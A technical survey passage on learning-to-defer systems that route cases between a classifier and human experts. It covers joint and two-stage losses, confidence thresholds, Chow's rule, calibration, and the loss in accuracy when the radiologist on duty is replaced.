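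Montreuil and colleagues report the classifier's accuracy without expert help. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary classifier reached about 91%. They also trained classifiers with simulated experts whose skills overlapped almost completely, using a loss called the asymmetric softmax. Accuracy was 83.1% when the classifier was trained with eight experts and 68.0% with 32. This loss also uses the classifier's scores to estimate the experts' accuracy, so errors in those estimates disturb the classifier, and the disturbance can grow with each expert added.

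### Remedies and what they cost the team

The most direct way to protect the classifier is to mix some ordinary training into the loss. Mozannar and colleagues use a weight w between 0 and 1:

loss = −w · log(p_y + 1{m = y} · p_⊥) − (1 − w) · log q_y

Here q_y is the probability the softmax gives the true answer when "defer" is left out. The second term trains the classifier on every case, including those the expert will take. On the coin-flip film above, a weight of 0.5 would raise the score for "abnormal" by about 0.25 units per step.

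With the mixture, training is no longer guaranteed to find a perfect classifier and rejector when such a pair exists. To compensate, the designer has to search for the best deferral threshold on held-back cases. A small w also weakens the rejector. Mozannar and colleagues found that the system then behaved like confidence-based rejection, and that people were least accurate on the cases it deferred to them. So a designer who lowers w to protect the classifier can lose the 2 points that specialisation adds in the example, and may also lose some of the 3 points from routing. The benchmark results for the 2023 loss in the previous section already include this mixture, with w tuned on held-back data to improve the team's performance rather than the classifier's alone.

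Two-stage training avoids all three sources of weakness. In the example, the team loses the 2 points it gained from specialisation. The loss may be smaller on real tasks, since joint training gained so little with human answers. Mozannar and colleagues recommend trying a two-stage system first.

A rejector fitted afterwards can also take account of a charge without harming the classifier. Narasimhan and colleagues propose two ways to do this:

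- **Correcting the threshold.** One network estimates both the chance of each answer and the expert's chance of error, ε(x), with no charge in the loss. The system defers when the classifier's own chance of error is at least ε(x) + c. The designer can change c at any time without retraining.
- **Training only the rejector.** The designer freezes the classifier's scores and trains the "defer" score alone. Each case pulls towards deferral if the classifier got it wrong, and away from deferral in proportion to the cost of using the expert.

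On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, where the experts were networks trained on a subset of the classes, both methods beat the joint losses at most deferral rates, by the largest margin when the system deferred few cases. Of the two, correcting the threshold did slightly better on these tasks but worse on artificial data with a linear classifier, which couldn't estimate its own chance of error well. Neither method makes up for a poor classifier, and the paper proves a bound in which errors in the classifier's estimates add directly to the team's possible loss.

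For designers who want to keep joint training and also charge for deferral, Liu and colleagues remove the smoothing from the loss itself. The best rule compares "defer" only with the best answer, so only that answer needs the extra weight c. Training can't know which answer is best, so the loss uses whichever one has the highest share at that point:

loss = −log p_y − c · 1{m ≠ y} · log(max_i p_i) − (1 − c) · 1{m = y} · log p_⊥

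In the case with 100 possible answers, the top two shares become 0.82 and 0.09 instead of 0.08 and 0.02. Liu and colleagues prove that the corrected loss is consistent. In their experiments, the classifier's accuracy hardly changed as the charge rose, and the team did better than with the uncorrected loss in 47 of 48 comparisons, with a difference of 0.03 points in the other. The correction does not seem to hurt the team's performance, but it addresses only the weakness that comes from the charge.

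The same trick does not carry over directly to several experts. If the loss counted only the highest-scoring expert, it would jump whenever the top score passed from an expert who was right to one who was wrong, and gradient descent handles such jumps badly. PiCCE avoids them by choosing the highest-scoring expert among those who got the case right. The shares then shrink by a factor of at most two, however many experts there are.

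Montreuil and colleagues object that PiCCE lowers the scores of the other experts who were right. An expert who starts with a slightly higher score keeps being chosen, and the rejector may never learn to use a rare specialist. In their test on CIFAR-10 with eight overlapping experts, the PiCCE team scored 85.8%, five points below an ordinary classifier alone. PiCCE did well in its original paper's tests, where most of the simulated experts had different specialities, so its performance probably depends on how much the experts overlap.

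Montreuil and colleagues propose what they call a decoupled surrogate, which separates the two estimates completely. A softmax over the K answers gives the classifier's shares, and a separate output u_j estimates the chance that expert j is right. With t_j equal to 1 if expert j got the case right and 0 otherwise, the loss is

loss = −log p_y − (λ/J) · Σ_j [ t_j · log u_j + (1 − t_j) · log(1 − u_j) ]

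where J is the number of experts and λ sets how much weight their part of the loss has. The system defers to the expert with the highest u_j if that is above the classifier's highest share. A training step changes the classifier's scores exactly as ordinary training would, whatever the experts answered. So the experts can't flatten the scores, but the classifier can't specialise around them either. With one expert, this is close to the two-stage comparison of confidences, trained in a single run. In the example it would reach 90% with Expert 1, giving up the same 2 points.

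On CIFAR-10 with 32 overlapping experts, the decoupled classifier matched an ordinary one at 90.8% accuracy, and the team reached 91.9%. On forest-cover data, with five other models as experts, the classifier scored 94.1%, better than the 92.9% of one trained alone, but the team scored 93.4%. Protecting the classifier therefore doesn't ensure a good rejector. Deferral made the system slightly worse than its own classifier, even though choosing the right model for every case would have added almost ten points over the best single model.

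### When the weakness matters

As long as Expert 1 reads every type B film, the specialised classifier's weakness on type B causes no errors. Routine checks of the system's own reports won't reveal it either, because none of those reports are on type B films. On types A and C, which the system keeps, the specialised classifier is right 91% of the time and the general one 89%, so a hospital that checked only those reports would prefer the specialised classifier.

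The specialised classifier's weakness shows when no radiologist is available, for example at night, and it has to answer everything. It differs from the general classifier by only 2 points overall, but on type B it gets 40 films in 100 wrong, while the general one gets 20 wrong. If type B includes a dangerous finding, that difference matters far more than the overall one. An auditor who tests the specialised classifier alone might reject it for the same weakness, even though it makes a better team with Expert 1.

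The lost accuracy can also show when Expert 2 replaces Expert 1, even if the hospital refits the rejector perfectly, so that each case goes to whichever of the classifier and Expert 2 is more accurate.

| | Specialised classifier, refitted rejector | General classifier, refitted rejector |
|---|---|---|
| Type A (60%) | 95% (classifier) | 95% (classifier) |
| Type B (20%) | 70% (Expert 2) | 80% (classifier) |
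| Type C (20%) | 85% (Expert 2) | 85% (Expert 2) |
| Team accuracy | 88% | 90% |
| Deferral rate | 40% | 20% |

The whole difference comes from type B. Expert 2 is right on only 70% of these films, which is better than the specialised classifier but worse than the general one. The specialised classifier's advantage on type C no longer helps, because Expert 2 is better than either classifier there. The specialised system also needs twice as much of Expert 2's time. If Expert 2 could read only 20% of films, the specialised system would defer type B and reach 87%, while the general system would stay at 90%.

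If the new expert were right on at least 80% of type B films, they would do at least as well there as the general classifier, so the specialised classifier's errors on type B wouldn't matter.

Refitting the rejector is comparatively easy. It needs only an estimate of Expert 2's accuracy on each type of film, which some methods can make from a small sample of decisions. Mou and colleagues show that when an expert's accuracy changes over time, the best rejector changes but the best classifier stays the same. This result supports refitting the rejector alone only if the classifier was already close to the best possible one. The specialised classifier was not close to it, so even a perfect rejector can't lift this team above 88%.

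Data on Expert 2 can't repair the classifier, which lacks training on type B films with known diagnoses. A hospital that had kept a copy of the general classifier could switch back to it and reach 90%. Otherwise, someone would have to retrain the tailored classifier on the original films, and a hospital that had bought the system might have neither the films nor the right to retrain the classifier.

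## Deferring on the model's confidence alone

A hospital that doesn't want to depend on one radiologist's strengths can train an ordinary classifier and defer every film on which its confidence falls below a threshold. In the example, this is the general classifier, which learned nothing from either expert. The designer trains it on all the diagnosed films, corrects its confidence using films held back from training, and sets the threshold.

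### Calibrating the confidence

A classifier's confidence is usually the largest probability the softmax gives to any answer. Confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the classifier is right. For example, a calibrated classifier is right on 80% of the films where its confidence is 80%. Neural networks tend to be overconfident. The usual correction, temperature scaling, divides every score by the same number, the temperature, before applying the softmax. The designer picks the temperature that best fits the held-back films. If "abnormal" scores 4 more than "normal", the confidence is 98%. A temperature of 4 reduces the gap to 1 and the confidence to 73%.

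In *Safety-Flag* (2026), the best temperatures for general-purpose language models that moderate content were between 2.7 and 9.0, so every model was badly overconfident. Temperature scaling cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. It didn't change which cases a model would defer at a given deferral rate, because it kept the cases in the same order of confidence. When each model deferred its least confident half, its error rate on the rest was 7 to 14 points lower than with a random half deferred. That gain depended on how well confidence ranked errors below correct decisions, which calibration doesn't measure.

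With more than two possible answers, temperature scaling can slightly change how cases rank by confidence. Other corrections can make the ranking worse. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) cites evidence of this for histogram binning, which replaces each confidence with the average accuracy of cases with similar confidence.

### Chow's rule and the choice of threshold

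Chow's rule derives the threshold from a cost. Suppose that a mistake costs 1 and handing over a case costs d. Keeping film x costs 1 − κ(x) on average, where κ(x) is the classifier's chance of being right, so the system should

defer when 1 − κ(x) > d, that is, when κ(x) < 1 − d.

With two answers and d = 0.2, the system reports "abnormal" if the probability of "abnormal" is above 80%, reports "normal" if it is below 20%, and otherwise defers. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that 88% and 96% lead to the same decision, so a method only has to learn which side of each threshold a case is on.

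The rule has no separate term for the expert, but d has to account for what happens after the system defers. If the expert's accuracy is a, whichever cases are deferred, and the designer adds a penalty c for the expert's time, then d = (1 − a) + c and the system defers when κ(x) < a − c. For a radiologist who is right 90% of the time and a penalty of 0.05, the system defers when its confidence is below 85%.

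Many designers can't assign a numerical penalty to a deferral, but they may have a target error rate for the cases the system keeps, or a fixed amount of expert time. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that either constraint leads to the same kind of rule as Chow's, with a different threshold.

Suppose the hospital wants at most 10% errors among the films that the system reports itself. The general classifier gets 8.75% of type A and B films wrong, combined, and 13% of all films. The best rule keeps types A and B and a random quarter of type C, which brings the error to exactly 10%. The random choice is needed only because all type C films have the same confidence. The classifier is wrong on 30% of the type C films it keeps, three times the target, but the rule still meets the target because it applies to the average over all the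 films kept.

When expert time is fixed, the designer sorts the held-back films by confidence and sets the threshold so that the share below it matches what the expert has time to read. Only the order matters, so an uncalibrated score works just as well.

### Chow's rule as a ratio of two populations

*Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* derives the same rule in another way. Imagine changing how common each kind of film is so that the classifier makes fewer mistakes, while paying a penalty for moving away from the real mix of films. With a standard measure of distance between populations (the KL divergence), the best change multiplies the frequency of film x by a number proportional to exp(−(1 − κ(x))/γ), where γ is the strength of the penalty. Films that the classifier often gets wrong become rarer. The same can be done for the expert, whose chance of being right is α(x).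 Dividing the classifier's frequency by the expert's gives, up to a constant,

exp((κ(x) − α(x)) / γ)

This ratio is small where the expert has a large advantage, so deferring when it is below a cutoff is the same as deferring when α(x) − κ(x) is above some penalty c. That is the best rule for a fixed classifier. If the real population replaces the expert's, the ratio depends only on κ(x), and the cutoff gives Chow's original rule.

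In practice, the rejector can be a network trained to tell the two altered populations apart. In learning to do this, it learns the ratio, so the designer can then move the cutoff to reach any deferral rate without retraining. Computing the exact weights requires knowing κ(x) and α(x) for every film, so the method trains on approximate weights computed from single cases with known answers.

### When one threshold is the best possible rule

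The best rejector defers a film when the expert's advantage, α(x) − κ(x), is positive and keeps the film when it is negative. A confidence threshold defers every film on which the model's confidence is below some level t and keeps the rest. It makes the same decisions as the best rejector if the expert's advantage is positive below t and negative above it.

An expert who is equally accurate on all films always satisfies this, because the advantage falls steadily as the classifier's confidence rises. The condition can also hold when the expert is less accurate on films where the classifier is less confident. Suppose the expert is right on 70% of films where the classifier's confidence is 50%, and on 95% where it is 100%, with accuracy rising linearly in between. The advantage is then positive up to a confidence of 90% and negative beyond it.

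In the running example, Expert 2 meets the condition and Expert 1 does not:

| Case type | General classifier's confidence | Advantage of Expert 1 | Advantage of Expert 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 70% | −5 points | +15 points |
| B | 80% | +15 points | −10 points |
| A | 95% | −5 points | −5 points |

The best rule for Expert 1 defers only type B. No confidence threshold can do this, because type C has lower confidence than type B and would also be deferred.

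When expert time is charged for or limited, the system should first defer the cases where the expert's advantage over the classifier is largest, so it is no longer enough for that advantage to change sign only once as confidence rises. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) proved in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* that a confidence threshold matches the best rule at every deferral rate if confidence ranks the cases in the same order as the classifier's lead over the expert.

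Even perfectly calibrated confidence can be a poor guide to when to defer. A classifier can be 80% confident on two kinds of film, and right on 80% of each, while the expert is excellent on one and poor on the other. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) proved a general version of this in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*. A rejector that estimates the expert's average accuracy for each group of cases is optimal only if the groups separate the cases where the expert is better from the rest. The more specific the expert's skills, the finer the groups have to be. If the expert also uses information that the system lacks, even the system's best rejector usually does worse than one with that information.

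*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) provides some evidence that real people can come close to the condition. In its experiment, 1,501 online participants each judged 30 statements as true or false and were shown a calibrated estimate from GPT-4o of the chance that each statement was true. People did better than the model when its estimate was between 33% and 69%, and worse outside that range, so their advantage changed sign once, at a model confidence of about two thirds. When the model's estimate was 50%, people were right 62% of the time.

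From these measurements, Agarwal and colleagues predicted that the model alone would be 73.3% accurate and people without its help 67.3%. Deferring the uncertain statements to people who couldn't see the model's estimates would reach 74.8%, and showing them the estimates would add only 0.3 points. In a second experiment, all five arrangements tested came within 1.6 points of the predictions. The participants were laypeople and the curve averages over all of them, so it may not reveal individuals with particular strengths. The gain from deferral shrinks as the model improves. With GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, the best rule would still send some statements to people, but the team would do only negligibly better than the model alone.

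### Specialists, noisy labels and shifted data

Jitkrittum and colleagues examined three conditions in which a confidence threshold does badly. They studied cascades, in which a small classifier passes cases to a larger one, so their "expert" is a second neural network.

Deferring on the model's confidence alone can fail when the second network is a specialist. In one experiment, a small network learned all the classes in ImageNet, a large photograph collection. A larger network learned from every photograph in the 119 dog classes but only a fraction of the others. When that fraction was 100%, a threshold on the small network's confidence did about as well as a rule that compared the two networks' confidence on each photograph. When it was 4% or 2%, the threshold deferred many photographs of other things, which the dog specialist got wrong, while the comparison rule gained accuracy by deferring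 only dogs.

Comparing both networks' confidence means running the second one on every photograph, which defeats the purpose of a cascade. So the researchers also trained a very small network to predict, from the first classifier's output alone, where the second would do better. This beat the confidence threshold, especially at low deferral rates. But with 8% of the other photographs, where the specialist's weaknesses were harder to predict, one version fitted its training data closely and did poorly on new photographs.

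Label noise causes a different problem. When Jitkrittum and colleagues gave random labels to the training images in 10 or 25 of CIFAR-100's 100 classes, both networks were close to guessing on those classes. The small network's confidence there was low, so the threshold wasted computation by sending these images to the larger network, which couldn't get them right either. The learned rules did better because they could leave such images with the small network.

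The remaining condition is a difference between the training data and later cases. Both networks were trained on data where some classes had 500 images and the others had 50, then tested on equal numbers of images from each class. The larger network did better on the rare classes, but the small network's confidence was a poor guide to which cases benefited from this advantage.

*Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* repeated these tests on CIFAR-100 and on medical images. All the methods performed similarly on clean data. On altered data, the confidence threshold always did worse than the density-ratio method, and it did extremely badly when the second network specialised in some kinds of skin lesion.

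The argument about specialists uses only each party's chance of being right, so it applies to a radiologist as much as to a network, and Expert 1 is a specialist in type B. The effect may be smaller for people, though, because a network that has seen almost nothing but dogs is far more uneven in its accuracy than a radiologist, who trained on the whole range of films. That would fit the 2023 benchmark by Mozannar and colleagues, in which confidence-only rejection often matched or beat the learned methods when the answers came from real people.

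Label noise affects the radiologist too when a film is too ambiguous for anyone to read correctly. But if the hospital's labels are wrong, deferring makes sense, because the radiologist didn't learn from those labels and may still read the films well. A shift in the data makes the classifier's confidence unreliable no matter who takes the deferred cases. A rejector fitted to a radiologist's record could correct for this only if the record contained enough examples of the rare findings.

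### Confidence against learned deferral on eye images

Changes in the data may affect learned deferral rules more than they affect a measure of uncertainty. Wundram and Baumgartner (2025), in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, tested this on 101,442 photographs of the back of the eye. The task was to detect glaucoma, which about 3% of the images showed. They used 70% of the images for training, 20% for validation and 10% for testing.

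The study compared two learned methods, neither of which used any doctor's answers. The one-stage method uses a loss from Mao and colleagues to train the classifier and a "defer" output together. The two-stage method trains an ensemble of networks, then a small network that takes the ensemble's outputs and uncertainty and either answers or defers. In both losses, the designer sets a fixed weight on "defer" that is the same for every image. The methods therefore learn where the classifier is likely to be wrong and are not tailored to an expert.

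The other five methods measure uncertainty and defer above a threshold. The simplest uses the softmax confidence. The rest produce ten answers per image and use the variance between them as the uncertainty:

- An ensemble uses ten networks trained from different random starting points.
- SWAG records how a network's weights move during training, fits a bell curve to them and draws ten sets of weights from it.
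- Monte Carlo (MC) dropout runs one network ten times with a random fifth of the units in one layer switched off.
- A Bayesian neural network learns a range of values for each weight and draws from it.

Wundram and Baumgartner's study included no expert, so they could not measure team accuracy. They instead measured balanced accuracy on the images the system kept, which should rise with the deferral rate if the system is deferring the images it would misclassify.

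On ordinary test images, both learned methods improved as they deferred more images, then got worse, one from a deferral rate of about 15% and the other from about 40%. The rate was also hard to control because it depended on a cost parameter set before training. Wundram and Baumgartner therefore trained ten versions of each method, and small changes in the parameter caused large jumps in the rate. The two-stage method had learned a shortcut of mostly deferring images with glaucoma, including ones it would have classified correctly, and deferring those takes up a doctor's time without correcting an error.

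As they deferred more, accuracy rose for softmax confidence, SWAG and the Bayesian network, as it should, but fell steadily for MC dropout. The uncertainty methods also made it hard to set a threshold. Most of their uncertainty values were close to zero, so a tiny change in the threshold could send every image to the doctor. For the Bayesian network, the useful thresholds differed only in the fourth or fifth decimal place. Setting the threshold from a ranking of the images would probably avoid much of this problem.

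Next, they added five levels of random noise or blur to the test images. Blur made little difference. With noise, the two-stage method got worse at every deferral rate, so it was deferring images it would have classified correctly. The one-stage method sometimes deferred less when the penalty for deferring was lowered. SWAG did best and MC dropout worst. Under noise, only SWAG and the Bayesian network still behaved as expected, while plain softmax confidence, the method closest to ordinary confidence-based rejection, did not.

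They also tested images from another dataset, Chákṣu, taken with a camera not used for the original images. The table gives each method's accuracy with no deferral. Guessing would achieve a balanced accuracy of 0.5.

| Method | Glaucoma images detected, original data | Balanced accuracy, original data | Balanced accuracy, new camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 53.2% | 0.735 | 0.444 |
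| Ensemble | 49.4% | 0.735 | 0.508 |
| SWAG | 70.5% | 0.766 | 0.461 |
| MC dropout | 64.6% | 0.766 | 0.552 |
| Bayesian network | 39.0% | 0.674 | 0.541 |
| Learned deferral, one-stage | 64.3% | 0.746 | 0.548 |
| Learned deferral, two-stage | 44.2% | 0.711 | 0.496 |

Every method was close to guessing on the new camera's images, so Wundram and Baumgartner did not test deferral there. The new camera was the only realistic change in the data, and it was too severe to show which kind of method handles such changes better. They acknowledge that they tested only two learned methods on a single dataset. Their model selection may also have favoured one kind of method, since they chose the uncertainty models by classification performance at high specificity and the learned ones by training loss on validation images.

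The results are a reason to prefer a good uncertainty measure over a learned "defer" output when the images may change. They don't show what happens when the expert changes, because the experiment didn't include an expert.

### The result still depends on the expert

Suppose the radiologist has time for a fifth of the films. The general classifier is least confident on type C, so the hospital defers type C, whoever is on duty. With Expert 1, who is less accurate than the classifier on these films, the team scores 86%, one point below the classifier alone. With Expert 2 it scores 90%. The same rule gives results four points apart for two experts whose overall accuracy differs by one point.

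Other thresholds give other results:

| Threshold | Types deferred | Deferral rate | Team accuracy with Expert 1 | Team accuracy with Expert 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% or lower | None | 0% | 87% | 87% |
| Above 70%, up to 80% | C | 20% | 86% | 90% |
| Above 80%, up to 95% | B and C | 40% | 89% | 88% |
| Above 95% | All | 100% | 86% | 85% |

The best threshold for Expert 2 is worse for Expert 1 than any other option except deferring everything. Expert 1 does best with a higher threshold, which takes twice as much of their time and still falls one point short of the 90% that a rejector fitted to Expert 1 reaches by deferring only type B.

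The designer therefore needs to know something about the experts to choose a threshold, even if the rule doesn't use that information afterwards. Setting a target error rate for the films the system keeps, or a target deferral rate, avoids this need but doesn't predict how well the team will do. Chow's rule with the expert's overall accuracy in place of *a* sets the threshold at 86% for Expert 1 and 85% for Expert 2. Both thresholds defer types B and C. That is the best choice for Expert 1 but lowers the team's accuracy by two points with Expert 2, because overall accuracy is a poor guide to accuracy on the hard films.

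The designer needs to know the expert's accuracy on the low-confidence films. *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (2022) uses this kind of information to set the threshold for an image classification task. For each possible threshold, it combines the classifier's accuracy on the images above it with people's accuracy on those below, and picks the threshold with the highest total. The same principle applies to methods that use a different signal of doubt, such as *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025), which defers whenever a statistical procedure leaves more than one plausible answer.

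This takes less data than learning where an expert is strong, but still a fair amount. If the hospital had each radiologist read 200 type C films, its estimate of each one's accuracy would typically be off by about three points. The hospital could then tell that Expert 2, at 85%, should take these films, but it couldn't be sure that Expert 1, at 65%, should leave them to a classifier that gets 70% right.

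## What happens when the expert is replaced

Suppose Expert 2 replaces Expert 1 and nobody changes the software. The classifier gives the same answers as before, and the rejector hands over the same films. Tailor, Patra and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Defer to a Population*, warn that a system customised to one person "will break" when the person changes, and that a hospital would need a new system each time the doctor on duty changed. The formula for team accuracy shows how much the frozen system loses.

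### The change in team accuracy

Write α₁(x) and α₂(x) for the two experts' chances of being right on film x. The replacement leaves the classifier's chance κ(x) and the rejector's decision r(x) as they were. Subtracting the old team accuracy from the new one therefore cancels everything except the deferred films:

change in team accuracy = E[ r(x) · (α₂(x) − α₁(x)) ]

Replacing the expert changes the system's accuracy by the deferral rate multiplied by the average accuracy gap between the new expert and the old one on the deferred films. The change doesn't depend on the classifier's accuracy or on Expert 2's skill on the films that the system keeps.

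Both systems tailored to Expert 1 defer only type B films. These make up a fifth of all films, and Expert 2 is 25 points worse on them than Expert 1, so each team loses 5 points when Expert 2 takes over. Expert 2 is 20 points better than Expert 1 on type C, but neither team benefits because the systems don't defer those films.

| Frozen system | Team accuracy with Expert 1 | Team accuracy with Expert 2 | Its classifier alone |
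|---|---|---|---|
| General classifier, rejector fitted to Expert 1 | 90% | 85% | 87% |
| Specialised classifier, trained jointly for Expert 1 | 92% | 87% | 85% |

The experts' overall accuracy differs by one point, but replacing one with the other lowers each team's accuracy by five points. The two-stage system is then two points less accurate than its own classifier, because it sends type B films to a radiologist who gets 70% of them right when the classifier would get 80%. The hospital would do better to switch off deferral in that system. The jointly trained system is still more accurate than its own classifier, which gets only 60% of type B films right, but its 87% accuracy is no higher than the general classifier achieves without a radiologist.

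Confidence-based rejection follows the same formula, so a threshold that defers only type C gains 4 points when the expert changes, while one that defers types B and C loses 1. A confidence threshold can therefore also do worse after a replacement, but it doesn't do so systematically, whereas a tailored rejector does.

To see why, suppose that the hospital draws both experts at random from the same pool and fits a rejector to the first one, with the classifier fixed. Write ᾱ(x) for the pool's average accuracy on film x, which is also the replacement's expected accuracy. Averaged over possible first experts, the change on film x is

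E[ r(x) · (ᾱ(x) − α₁(x)) ] = −Cov( r(x), α₁(x) )

The covariance can't be negative, because the rejector defers the film when α₁(x) is high and keeps it when α₁(x) is low. So replacing the expert lowers the team's accuracy on average, or at best leaves it unchanged. The rejector deferred films on which the first expert was unusually good, and the next expert is likely to be closer to average on them. A confidence threshold makes the same decision whoever the first expert is, so the covariance is zero, and the gains and losses cancel over many replacements.

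### Regret

A fall in accuracy doesn't show whether the frozen rejector is at fault, since a weaker expert would make any team worse. Regret separates the two by comparing the frozen rule with the best rule for the new expert, using the same classifier. The frozen rule loses accuracy only where it picks the wrong one of the classifier and Expert 2:

regret = E[ |α₂(x) − κ(x)| · 1{film x goes to the less accurate of the two} ]

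With the general classifier, the frozen rejector makes two kinds of mistake. It defers type B, where the classifier is 10 points better than Expert 2, and this lowers team accuracy by 2 points. It leaves type C to the classifier, where Expert 2 is 15 points better, and this lowers team accuracy by another 3 points. The regret is 5 points, the gap between the frozen team's 85% accuracy and the 90% that a refitted rejector would reach.

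The jointly trained system has a regret of 1 point. Deferring type B is still right, because even Expert 2 beats the specialised classifier there. Keeping type C loses 5 points, but only on a fifth of the films. The regret makes the system look better than it is, because it takes the weakened classifier as given. The frozen joint team is 3 points below the general classifier with a refitted rejector.

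The difference between the experts limits how large the regret can be. Suppose the rejector was the best one for Expert 1. If it defers a film, then α₁(x) ≥ κ(x), and if deferring that film is a mistake with Expert 2, then α₂(x) < κ(x). The classifier's chance therefore lies between the two experts' chances. The same is true, the other way round, of a film that the rejector wrongly keeps. In both cases, the gap between Expert 2 and the classifier is no larger than the gap between the two experts, and averaging over all films gives

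regret ≤ E[ |α₂(x) − α₁(x)| ]

In the example, the right-hand side is 9 points, from a 25-point gap on a fifth of the films and a 20-point gap on another fifth. If the rejector was already imperfect for Expert 1, the bound must also include its regret with Expert 1. A hospital can't estimate the bound from overall accuracy, because the bound uses the size of the gap on each kind of film, and in overall accuracy the differences on B and C nearly cancel.

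Tailor and colleagues show both kinds of mistake in a simulation. The cases fell into three clusters, and in one of them the classifier could only guess. Each expert was right on 1%, 80% or 95% of cases in every cluster. A single rejector was fitted to the experts' average accuracy on each kind of case. Its boundary was the same whichever expert was available, so it deferred too many cases to the worst expert and too few to the best. An expert who is wrong 99% of the time on a question with two answers is an artificial extreme, but any fixed rejector makes the same mistakes on a smaller scale.

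A hospital that keeps the frozen system running would find only part of the problem. If it later learns the true diagnoses, it can see that Expert 2 does badly on type B. But it can't see that Expert 2 would do well on type C, which accounts for 3 of the 5 points of regret, because the system never sends those films to anyone. The random audit readings that Nash and colleagues propose would reveal this.

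### How real experts differ

If one radiologist is a few percentage points more accurate than another on every film, replacing one with the other changes the team's accuracy by that difference times the deferral rate. Tailoring deferral to one expert is both valuable and sensitive to a change of expert only when experts are strong on different films.

Experts differ in overall performance. In *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms*, 28 radiologists read the same 200 mammograms. Their sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, ranged from 63% to 97%, and their specificity, the share of healthy women they correctly cleared, ranged from 34% to 85%. Only about 30 of the women had cancer, so each reader's sensitivity has a standard error of about 7 points, and chance could explain much of that range. The standard error for specificity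 is under 4 points, so the differences in specificity are mostly real. The seven readers who didn't routinely interpret mammograms caught about as many cancers as the other 21 (84% against 85%) but correctly cleared fewer healthy women (56% against 66%).

Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, report a similar spread on chest X-rays. Among 140 radiologists working without AI, sensitivity ranged from 20.0% to 92.7% and specificity from 81.5% to 99.2%. The middle half of the radiologists spanned only 15.3 percentage points in sensitivity and 4.0 in specificity. Most read only 30 cases without AI, drawn from a pool of 324, so part of the spread comes from luck and from some radiologists getting harder cases.

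Differences in sensitivity and specificity between radiologists often come from how readily they call a film abnormal. A radiologist who does so more readily is right more often on diseased films and less often on healthy ones. A rejector could use this difference, but only to the extent that it can predict from the film whether it is diseased or healthy.

A comparison of fracture readings shows the same pattern as the running example. *Discrepancies between Radiology Specialists and Residents in Fracture Detection from Musculoskeletal Radiographs* found no significant overall difference between specialists, who missed 5.7% of findings, and residents, who missed 7.6%. On shoulders, however, specialists were right in 95% of cases and residents in 83%. The two groups had different training, so the study doesn't show that two specialists would differ in the same way. The shoulder gap could also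 be partly chance, since shoulders were only one of several body regions compared.

Evidence that readers disagree is easier to find than evidence that they have different strengths. In *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, three radiologists judged six findings on each of 1,100 chest X-rays. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.51 for fractures and for an enlarged heart but 0.18 for nodules. They disagreed about fluid in the lungs and enlarged hearts mainly because they used different thresholds for "abnormal", and about fractures mainly because individual readers missed subtle ones.

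A radiologist who overlooks a fracture one day may catch it the next. If two radiologists are each right on 80% of some kind of film and their errors are independent, they disagree on 32% of those films (when there are two possible answers), yet a rejector should treat them identically. Experts can therefore disagree often and still be interchangeable.

Error consistency has a similar limitation. *Beyond accuracy*, a 2020 paper comparing people with neural networks, uses this measure to test whether two observers make mistakes on the same images more often than chance. It takes the share of images that both get right or both get wrong, and applies Cohen's kappa:

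error consistency = (observed share − share expected by chance) / (1 − share expected by chance)

In the running example, if the experts' slips are independent within each type, the observed share is 74.9% and the expected share 75.2%, so the error consistency is about −0.01. Two identical experts with the same accuracy on every film and independent slips would score 0. The measure can't distinguish these cases, although replacement causes a 5-point loss in the first and is harmless in the second. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) adds that the score can never be high when two observers' accuracies differ substantially. A designer needs to measure each expert's accuracy on each kind of case, using enough cases to average out the slips.

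Radiologists seem to share some strengths. In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024), radiologists and eight leading algorithms did about equally well at detecting atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. But on a subset of 29.6% of the films, the radiologists did better than every algorithm. Deferring films like these to a radiologist should remain worthwhile when the radiologist changes.

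The largest collection of individual answers, CIFAR-10H, comes from crowd workers labelling small photographs. According to *No Need for Learning to Defer?*, 2,571 people each labelled 200 images, with an average accuracy of 94.87% and a standard deviation of 5.28 points. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of only about 1.6 points over 200 images, so the annotators do differ in overall accuracy. Individual strengths are harder to estimate because, with ten classes, each person saw only around 20 images per class. An estimate of someone's accuracy on cats, for example, could easily be off by 5 to 7 points.

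There is good evidence that experts differ in overall accuracy and in how readily they call a film abnormal, but little evidence that individual experts have distinct, stable strengths. Most studies with many readers gave each person too few cases to show such strengths if they exist.

### Testing for fragility

Designers usually test a deferral system by holding out some cases, which shows how it performs on new films read by the same person. To test whether it still works with a different expert, they have to hold out whole experts. They fit the system to one person's record, freeze it, and score it with the answers of people whose records were not used in training. The films should also be new.

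Changing the expert in the test can change which system ranks first. At a deferral rate of 20%, a test with Expert 1 on new films would put the joint system first with 92%, followed by the two-stage system with 90% and the confidence threshold with 86%. A test with Expert 2 would put the confidence threshold first with 90%, followed by the joint system with 87% and the two-stage system with 85%.

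Systems need to be compared at equal deferral rates because the change in accuracy when the expert is replaced is proportional to the deferral rate. If a system defers only 5% of films, replacing the expert barely changes its accuracy, however closely it was fitted to the original expert. A system that defers more can also look safer just because it uses more expert time. The accuracy of the threshold that defers types B and C changes less than that of any system above, but only because it uses twice as much expert time.

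The average over held-out experts can hide an expert with whom the system does worse than its classifier alone, so a test should also report the result with the worst expert. Chance can make that result look worse than it is. If a team is right 90% of the time with each of 20 experts, and the test scores each on 200 films, the lowest of the 20 scores will typically be about 4 points too low. It is fairer to pick the worst expert on half of the films and report that expert's score on the other half.

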